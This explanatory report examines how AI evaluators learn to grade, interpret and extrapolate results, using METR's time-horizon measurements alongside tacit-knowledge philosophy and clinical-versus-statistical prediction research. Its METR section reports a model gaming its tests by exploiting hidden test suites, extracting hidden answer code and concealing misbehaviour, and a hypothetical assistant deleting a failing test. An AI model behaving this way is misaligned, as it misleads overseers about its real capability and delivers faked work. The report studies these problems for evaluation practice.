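# How AI evaluators learn to interpret results: written protocols and supervised experience

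## What it takes to interpret an AI evaluation result

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. AI companies evaluate their own models, and so do nonprofit groups, universities and government institutes outside those companies. Evaluators are the people who run these tests and report what the results show. Companies and officials use these reports when deciding whether to release a model, what safeguards it needs and who may access it.

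Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls benchmarking the field's de facto method. It appeals to evaluators because they can compare different models on the same tasks. In red-teaming, which is less standardized, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, for example by coaxing it into revealing private data, and adjust their approach based on its responses.

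Much recent testing concerns agents, models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent needs a harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and manages its tools and memory. Each run produces a transcript, a full record that includes the agent's messages and tool calls. An evaluation can produce a thousand transcripts, so evaluators often hand part of the reading to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's outputs.

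### Grading, interpretation and extrapolation

"Judging the results" can refer to three different tasks. Grading is deciding whether one output or one run passes or fails. Interpretation is deciding what a set of graded results shows about the system tested. Extrapolation is deciding what those results imply for a deployment that the test did not cover. A deployment is a particular use of the system, with its users, tools, safeguards and stakes.

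Suppose a coding assistant attempts 200 bug repairs and passes 140. In one run, it fixed the bug but also deleted a test that kept failing, and someone has to decide how to grade that run. Someone then has to interpret the 70% pass rate, which could show skill at repairing software or only skill at satisfying automatic checks. If a hospital wants the assistant to maintain its scheduling system, someone also has to extrapolate from these results, because none of the 200 repairs involved hospital software. A person could be very good at grading runs without knowing how to make that extrapolation.

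Schwartz and colleagues similarly distinguish measurement, which assigns a number or category to something, from evaluation, which puts that result in context. In their scheme, a benchmark can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer. Finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires program evaluation, which studies effects in real or realistic settings. They also observe that officials and standards bodies base minimum scores on benchmarks, yet benchmarks rarely come with a definition of "adequate" performance for a given policy purpose, so somebody has to supply one.

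### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was preparing to release. METR got three estimates of the same quantity, and the largest was more than twenty times the smallest.

The quantity is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. The model then attempts each task six times. From the passes and failures METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success at each task length. With length on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

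p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.

A model's time horizon is easy to misread. It describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can run by itself. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

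GPT-5.6 Sol cheated during METR's evaluation, and its estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same harness.

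| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The model's rank also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and below Anthropic's later Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, the model would rank far above both.

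The spread is wide because the suite contains few long tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Counting a handful of long failures as passes leaves almost nothing to constrain the curve, so h lands far beyond the longest task. METR found that if those runs are discarded instead, several informative long tasks have no data.

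Statistical modelling and the choice of tasks affect a model's estimated time horizon, as does the treatment of cheating. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

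METR has since revised the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks should help with the sparse data at the top of the range, but they don't settle how to score an exploit.

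### What a rule could settle

METR's written rules already settle a good deal. They specify how many times a model attempts each task, how to average the human times and which curve to fit, and they count cheating as failure. An evaluator who followed them would report 11.3 hours and nothing else.

Applying the rule still takes some judgement, because a grader has to know which constraints the task's designer "expected". METR's procedure allows for that judgement. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs before anyone changes a score.

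The larger difficulty is that the rule fixes the number without fixing what the number is good for. A run with cheating shows that the model did not solve the task honestly. It doesn't show that the model couldn't have. Which treatment makes sense therefore depends on the intended use:

- A firm that wants to hand the model long programming jobs should count cheating as failure, since a faked job is worth nothing to it and may cost something to detect.
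- An evaluator who wants to know whether the model could automate AI research has to worry that 11.3 hours is too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks had no exploit been available.
- For a security team that must decide whether to run the model near valuable systems, the exploits are themselves the finding, and the horizon hardly matters.

Advocates of written guidance could fairly suggest adding that list to the handbook, and doing so would help. But someone still has to recognise which entry a new deployment resembles, or notice that it resembles none of them, and it is an open question whether people can learn to do that from more text.

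METR interpreted the result using evidence from outside the suite, including other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-run trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. On that basis, METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below the lower "High" threshold too. METR's conclusion seems reasonable given this outside evidence, but it does not follow from the scoring rules.

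METR relied most on judgement when it interpreted the model's bad behaviour. Besides the cheating, METR noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. It was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such things, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. To tell whether a lower count of incidents is good or bad news, an evaluator has to know how the developer trained and monitored the model.

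Readers of a report often cannot check how evaluators interpreted a result. In November METR published an investigation of AI research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that measured scores on a capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimating how much of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI requires interpretation. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says METR's best guess was about 80%. It adds that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure and that METR acknowledged how heavily readers must rely on METR's judgement.

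### From the suite to a deployment

METR cautions against reading even a solid 11.3-hour figure as a direct measure of what the model could do for a company. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who would be slower than an employee who knows the code. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people score the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

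Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success threshold does not address reliable performance at all. With b set to 1 for illustration, the formula above gives a model with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours an 80% horizon of about 2.8 hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The right threshold depends on how serious a failure would be in the deployment.

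OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the gap is. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without human intervention. On those figures, the task length at which agents succeed half the time would probably be well below 11.3 hours. The comparison is loose because OpenAI estimated the durations itself and its staff's assignments differ from METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes data of this kind as proof that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what agents do in real work.

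Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark, partly because METR's tasks involve no other agents and seldom punish mistakes. That is probably too strong, because METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different absolute levels. The direction of change may therefore hold elsewhere even where the number of hours does not. To extrapolate from a result, an evaluator mainly needs to know which parts of it generalize.

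### How to tell whether an evaluator has judgement

Researchers need a way to tell whether evaluators have good judgement before asking how they acquire it. Researchers can measure how often an evaluator agrees with others, how accurate the evaluator is when the answer is known, how closely the evaluator's stated confidence matches that accuracy, and how well the evaluator's judgement transfers to unfamiliar cases.

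Agreement between evaluators is the easiest kind of evidence to collect and to overrate. Suppose two evaluators read the same 100 transcripts and flag those they think contain cheating.

| | Second evaluator flags | Second evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator flags | 5 | 5 |
| First evaluator passes | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 transcripts, which sounds impressive. But each flags only 10, and two people who flagged 10 at random would agree most of the time anyway. Both would flag a given transcript with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone yields 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the remaining room that the evaluators actually filled:

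κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The lower figure describes the table better than 90% does, because the evaluators agreed on only five of the 15 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa also depends on how common the flagged behaviour is. If each evaluator had flagged 50 transcripts, with 45 flagged by both and 45 passed by both, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappas from test sets with very different failure rates can therefore be misleading.

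Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the first example, that is 1 − 0.100/0.181, or about 0.45, nearly the same as kappa. Researchers use alpha when they have more than two graders, when some graders skipped some cases, or when the scores are ranks or quantities.

Neither statistic measures whether the evaluators are right. If 20 of the 100 transcripts contain cheating and both evaluators, having learned from the same examples, flag only the same 10, kappa is 1 even though they have missed half the cheating. Having several people review each flagged run protects against one person's mistake but not against a blind spot they all share, and they never see an exploit that nobody flags.

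Researchers need to measure an evaluator's accuracy against known answers. For grading, they can plant exploits in some transcripts and count how many the evaluator finds, and how many transcripts without exploits it flags by mistake. For interpretation, they could hold back some of the results and ask the evaluator to predict them. Extrapolation is much harder to check because the answer is known only after deployment, and the company may decide not to deploy.

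Evaluators also report how confident they are, and that confidence should be calibrated, which means that about 70% of the verdicts they give with 70% confidence should turn out right. The Brier score, a common measure that rewards calibration, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. An evaluator who is right 70% of the time and always claims 90% confidence scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Always claiming 50% would also score 0.25, and always claiming 70% would score 0.21. Calibration isn't enough on its own. If 10% of the transcripts in a set contain cheating, an evaluator who gave every transcript a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify which ones contain it.

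Transfer is the ability to judge cases correctly when they differ from those in one's training. One could test this by training people on transcripts from programming tasks and then giving them transcripts from a medical assistant. An evaluator who has only memorised examples, or a checklist that fits one benchmark, should do well on the programming transcripts and poorly on the medical ones. Transfer is closely related to the task of extrapolation, because anyone who extrapolates to a new deployment is by definition working on an unfamiliar case.

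### Documents, cases, or both

This report is about how people learn to interpret evaluation results well. A written protocol is a set of published instructions for running, scoring or reporting an evaluation. The term covers red-teaming handbooks and benchmark documentation, meaning the paper, data description and instructions that come with a fixed set of test tasks. Supervised experience is learning by judging particular cases and having someone experienced correct those judgements.

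Written protocols may be enough to teach people to interpret an evaluation result. If so, where existing protocols fall short, the remedy is to write better ones, with clearer definitions and explicit intended uses. Another possibility is that people need supervised cases because part of what a good evaluator knows is tacit, meaning they use it but nobody has put it into words. Or people may need both, because written criteria stay vague until a learner has seen them applied, and cases without criteria may pass on little more than one mentor's habits.

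These answers lead to different predictions. If documents suffice, newcomers who have only read a good protocol should match those who trained under an experienced evaluator, on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. If newcomers need both documents and supervised training, those who get both should do better than those who get only one. The answer may also differ by task. A page of instructions may well be enough for grading but quite inadequate for extrapolation.

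If written protocols were enough to interpret a result, a judge model might be able to follow them in place of a human. The early evidence is mixed at best. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involves interpreting test results, so this is only indirect evidence.

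In late 2026, governments and companies are asking evaluators for more than many evaluators think their results can support. In September the heads of six AI companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and California enacted two laws on evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes. The evaluators interviewed that month for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* were especially cautious about extrapolating from results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a single model to a system of several agents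 adds sources of variance to the result, and called the situation "a mess". Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce said it was hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient, though he counted them among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen also thought some findings were meaningful, including what he considered strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Time is also short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, while a voluntary standard among evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

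## Why written rules might fail to carry judgement, and why they might carry it better

Under METR's rule that cheating counts as failure, graders had to work out which strategies a task's designer would have allowed. METR could add a list of forbidden strategies, but a grader would then have to decide whether a new exploit belongs on the list. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century that all rules have this problem and that writing more of them cannot remove it. Since the 1920s, sociologists and psychologists have collected evidence that seems to favour explicit rules. When experts and simple explicit formulas predict the same outcomes, the formulas usually do at least as well. Almost none of this work concerns AI evaluation, so it applies to evaluators only by analogy.

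### The regress of rules

Immanuel Kant gave the classic philosophical argument that rules cannot convey judgement in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgement as the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. If a teacher tries to convey this ability through general instructions for applying rules, those instructions are also rules, so applying them takes judgement too. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot teach. A physician, a judge or a statesman might know many excellent rules and still misapply them, because they lack natural ability or have had too little practice with examples and real cases.

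Kant also had reservations about examples. He thought they sharpen judgement but seldom match a rule exactly, and that people who rely on them may stop trying to understand the rule in general. An evaluator who has learned from 20 transcripts of a single coding benchmark might not understand the rules well enough to apply them to a medical assistant.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult rules badly, for instance by picking the wrong one. If consulting a rule well required first consulting another rule, that rule would require yet another, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot in general consist of having considered the right propositions.

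Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) extends the difficulty to examples. A teacher shows a pupil how to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is continuing in the same way. He may misread any further explanation too, and any finite run of numbers fits many rules. For Wittgenstein, this regress ends in training and shared practice, where people correct one another until they follow the rule without interpreting it.

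In *The TEA Set*, Harry Collins (1974), a British sociologist of science, considers listing the rules for using the symbol *x* in school algebra. One rule might say that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and another that its meaning may differ between two equations. Collins observes that as the list grows, it comes to resemble a list of every past use of *x*, which is no guide to the next use.

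Wittgenstein also discussed judging whether someone's expression of feeling is genuine, which is much closer to what an evaluator does. He thought that some people are better at this than others, and that one can learn it through experience rather than from a course, with a teacher giving the right tip now and then. In his view there are rules, but they don't form a system, and only experienced people can apply them correctly. People who believe that evaluators need supervised experience hold roughly the same view about judging AI transcripts.

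The regress argument shows that an evaluator must know something beyond the written protocol, but not how much. Nearly all schoolchildren follow the instruction "add 2" in the same way, although it is as open to the regress as "assess whether the result generalises". The argument also doesn't show that new evaluators need a mentor, because a mentor's advice consists of words too, and a learner can misapply those as easily as a handbook. In some cases, ordinary schooling may already have supplied what the evaluator needs besides the text.

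The regress also isn't a problem where a machine can carry out the rule. METR's computers fit a logistic curve to passes and failures without anyone judging how to apply the formula, but people still have to judge what goes into the fit and what to conclude from it.

### Knowledge that people cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). One of his examples is riding a bicycle. In a simplified form, a cyclist who leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v stays balanced by following a curve of radius

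r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Most cyclists have never seen this formula, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off, because nobody can do the calculation while wobbling. Polanyi thought that such rules can guide people who already have some of the skill but cannot replace it.

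Another of his examples is closer to reading transcripts. A medical student listens to a radiologist discuss chest X-rays and at first sees only a heart, some ribs and a few blotches. After weeks of looking at X-rays while experts comment on them, the student starts to see the scars and signs of disease the experts describe. The student learns much of this from the experts' comments, but the comments help because the student can see the X-rays. On this account, a handbook with many annotated transcripts should teach more than one with only definitions, but less than a colleague who can answer questions about a new transcript.

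If Polanyi is right, automation could cut newcomers off from what they need to learn. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models an economy in which novices acquire tacit skill by doing routine work beside an expert. Automating that work raises output at first but can slow later growth by moving novices away from the best experts, even when the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Ide assumes, but does not test, that skill passes between people this way. But evaluators already use judge models to read some of their transcripts, and reading transcripts is routine work that a newcomer could learn from.

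### Which tacit knowledge could someone write down?

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. A better document would help with some of these but not others.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unwritten only because of the social relations between the people who have it and those who need it. Its holder may be keeping it secret, may not realise that the reader lacks it, or may never have noticed it. It could be written down once someone discovers that it is missing. If an evaluator knows that a certain harness cuts off long tool outputs, making capable models seem to give up halfway through a task, one paragraph in the instructions would pass that on.

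Somatic tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains. Physicists can describe how a cyclist balances, and engineers can build a machine that does it, but a learner can't use the description to ride. An experienced reader's quick sense that a transcript looks wrong may be the closest equivalent in evaluation. A program trained on that reader's past verdicts might reproduce them even if the reader could never state the criteria.

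Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding one in traffic, which requires knowing what local drivers expect of each other. He thinks nobody knows how to write such knowledge down and that people acquire it by taking part in the community. An evaluator's sense of what counts as cheating rather than ingenuity, or of how much evidence a release decision needs, looks like knowledge of this kind. Evaluators could record today's conventions, but part of the knowledge is recognising when a new case falls outside them.

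Collins may have underestimated how much can be learned from text. Language models learn mostly from text, and they now handle many social conventions that he would have called collective. But they needed far more text than any handbook contains, so their success is weak evidence of what a new evaluator could learn from 50 pages.

### Lasers and sapphire crystals

Collins's best-known evidence comes from physicists who tried to copy a device. In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days. In 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. He interviewed their members, and later interviewed people at the North American laboratories the technique had come from.

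Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, even with access to preprints and internal reports, and none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser also failed. Collins took this to mean that intermediaries could pass on the skill only if they had it themselves.

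One missing detail was where to put the capacitor. As Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A*, people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode so long that its inductance was too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too. This was relational knowledge, which a better article could have included in a few sentences.

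Experience also misled people. One laboratory that had built a working laser gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the machining impossibly difficult. But another British group had filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

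Thirty years later Collins studied a measurement, which is closer to what evaluators do. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal describes how slowly it stops ringing after something sets it vibrating. At frequency f, the amplitude falls as

A(t) = A₀ e^(−πft/Q)

so a higher Q means a longer ring. Physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for detectors of gravitational waves. A group at Moscow State University had reported a Q of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, but for about 20 years nobody elsewhere measured more than about 50 million. At a typical frequency of 40,000 vibrations per second, a crystal with the Moscow figure would take about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude, and one with the lower figure under five.

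*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a team at Glasgow University learned to measure a high Q in sapphire. Team members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high reading. The physicist came back in 1999, and after another week of work the group measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford on an American crystal, with no Russian present.

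The team had learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, to use fine silk instead of piano wire, and to do exploratory runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. All of that could go into a manual. The right amount of grease on the thread was harder to specify. The Moscow group's book mentions a fatty film, such as pork fat, but gives no way to say how much. One Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by the band of grease the thread left on the crystal.

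The most important lesson was how to interpret a low reading, which can mean that the crystal has a low Q or that energy is leaking away through the thread and clamp. The Glasgow team had been tempted to accept a low value when several runs in a morning agreed, but the visitor would adjust the set-up for days before believing it. An evaluator faces much the same choice when a model scores badly, because the cause may be the model's ability or a poor harness. Repeating the test gives a steadier number but doesn't show which of the two caused the low score.

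As part of his remedy, Collins proposed that experimenters publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, so that others know how long to persist. Evaluators could similarly report, for instance, how many versions of a harness they tried before accepting a low score.

These case histories show that skilled people can fail with the documents they have. They cannot show how well a good document would have worked, because many of the early laser articles were written to claim the discovery rather than to give instructions. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that authors never publish enough for others to repeat the work. Collins knew of one later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had first telephoned its authors, and the outcome was still unknown when Collins wrote.

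Collins also had no comparison group. Laboratories that arranged visits also gained access to withheld details and, in the sapphire case, confidence that the result was real, which kept them going through months of failure, so we can't tell from these histories how much of the benefit came from tacit knowledge. Collins acknowledged that his laser builders were probably "untypically suitable" for illustrating his thesis. Pinch (2013), a fellow sociologist of science, also questioned some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he drew from them.

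The laser analogy is weakest when evaluators extrapolate to untested deployments. A laser either works or it doesn't, so a learner finds out at once whether a visit helped. Scientists who dispute the correct result of an experiment lack that check. They need a competent experiment to find the right answer, but they can't tell who performed the experiment competently without already knowing the answer. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Evaluators who disagree about an untested deployment are in a similar position, and learning from an experienced colleague won't help them if the colleague is wrong.

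### Formulas against experts

Researchers in the second tradition asked more narrowly whether, given a set of facts about a person, an expert who weighs them mentally predicts better than a formula that combines them in a fixed way. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early answers in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Grove and Meehl (1996) describe several of them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

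In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

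In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only aptitude test scores and high school records. The counsellors also had an interview, a personality inventory and other information, but they predicted women's grades only about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

A 1941 study by Wittman is the most relevant to evaluators. She rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 items and used the total to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. Averaged across the outcome categories that Grove and Meehl list, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Many of the items were impressionistic judgements of the kind the staff made every day, so the scale still relied on expert observation. It replaced only the last step, in which someone combines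 the observations into a verdict.

Meehl found about 20 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement. He first counted one as a win for the experts, but he and Grove later rescored it as a tie. With that change, the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

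Grove and Meehl report that in one of these analyses, formulas did decisively better than experts in 64 studies, experts did decisively better in 8, and the remaining 64 were roughly level. They called a result decisive if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they don't identify a field where experts should be left to decide unaided. The result is more striking because the experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies.

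Professional training and years of experience made little or no difference to how well experts did compared with the formulas. This weakens the case for relying on veterans to evaluate AI. It doesn't refute the case for supervised experience, since many of these professionals had worked for years without anyone telling them which of their predictions were wrong.

Grove and Meehl describe their literature as almost entirely one-sided. This is fair in that experts rarely win outright, but it plays down the ties. They argue that a tie should count in the formula's favour because the formula costs less. That holds for parole boards with thousands of old files, but the formula may cost more than the expert if someone has to collect the outcomes first.

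### Why formulas win and what they need

A formula gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts, and people don't. Suppose an expert's verdicts would correlate 0.50 with the true outcome if the expert weighed the facts identically on every occasion. If the expert's verdicts on the same cases on two different days correlate only 0.64, inconsistency reduces the correlation with the outcome to

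0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40

A formula that used exactly the expert's average weights would keep the 0.50. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg confirmed this effect with clinicians diagnosing patients from personality tests. For most of them, a simple equation fitted to the clinician's own diagnoses was more accurate than the clinician.

Formulas also weigh evidence better. Suppose that 2% of runs contain a concealed exploit, and that an odd file name appears in 80% of those runs and in 10% of the others. Many readers who noticed the file name would be fairly sure that they had found an exploit. But the probability is only

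(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.14

because the honest runs are so much more numerous. People tend to give a vivid clue too much weight and the base rate too little, and a written calculation corrects for that.

The regress argument and Meehl's findings are compatible. A computer can combine a formula's inputs without judgement, but someone still needs judgement to choose and code those inputs, and to notice when the formula doesn't fit the case. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on a certain night nine weeks out of ten. A formula would put the chance for this week at 90%, but anyone who knew that he had just broken his leg would rightly ignore it. The risk is that experts mistake too many cases for exceptions like this and overrule the formula when they shouldn't.

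A formula based on outcomes also requires particular conditions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) mentions confidence in the list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. Burgess had all of this, including 3,000 recorded outcomes. A formula for AI deployments would require records of many deployments, with the evaluation results from before each one and the harm or success that followed.

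Goldberg's method partly avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because it needs only an expert's past verdicts. It would remove an evaluator's inconsistency but preserve their mistakes. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) try something similar for grading in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They interviewed experts about particular AI outputs, turned the reasoning into written standards, and built judge models to apply them to AI answers about the news. When two experts applied the standards independently, their agreement on whether an answer was politically neutral had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72.

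That is encouraging evidence that people can write down much of what goes into grading. But it shows agreement with experts rather than accuracy, and Forum AI, the company behind the paper, builds such evaluations. The team also spent several hundred hours on interviews across different fields, revising the standards against concrete examples as they went, so a good rubric may itself come from a lot of experience with cases.

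Most written protocols in AI evaluation list what evaluators should consider but let them decide how to weigh it, so they are not formulas in Meehl's sense. His findings support them only indirectly, because they favour fixed calculation over unaided judgement, not written advice over mentoring.

### When to trust experience

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied the good intuitions of fire commanders. They worked together for several years to find out why their conclusions differed, and they agreed that an intuitive judgement deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

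In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them and his predictions kept coming true. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also warn against identifying experts by reputation or credentials, because people may reason in ways that look expert without performing any better.

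In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argues that experts perform well in some fields and poorly in others because their tasks differ. By his account, weather forecasters and livestock judges perform well because their tasks have features that help them learn, while parole officers and stockbrokers perform poorly because their tasks mostly lack those features. Grading and extrapolation differ in several of these features.

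| Feature of tasks that experts do well | Grading one run | Extrapolating to a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | Yes, the transcript is fixed | No, users and tools keep changing |
| The decision is about things, not behaviour | Partly, as when code passes its tests | No |
| Similar cases recur | Often, within one benchmark | Seldom |
| Feedback is available | Within minutes, from a test or a colleague | Months later, if at all |
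| One can break the problem into parts | Usually | Only partly |
| Decision aids are common | Yes, including tests and judge models | Few |

Grading meets these conditions fairly well. A learner can judge 50 transcripts in a week, compare each verdict with a senior colleague's, and use planted exploits to check whether they both missed something. Interpretation meets them only partly. An evaluator who suspects that a bad harness caused a low score can sometimes improve the harness and find out within days, as the Glasgow physicists did with their thread. But no such experiment settles whether a benchmark measures the ability its name suggests.

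Extrapolation meets almost none of the conditions. Serious failures are rare, so evaluators gain experience of them slowly. If one deployment in 20 goes badly wrong, an evaluator who follows ten deployments has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The evaluator's advice also affects which outcomes anyone observes. If a company responds to a warning by adding safeguards and nothing happens, the evaluator can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there. Over ten years, an evaluator could become very confident without becoming more accurate.

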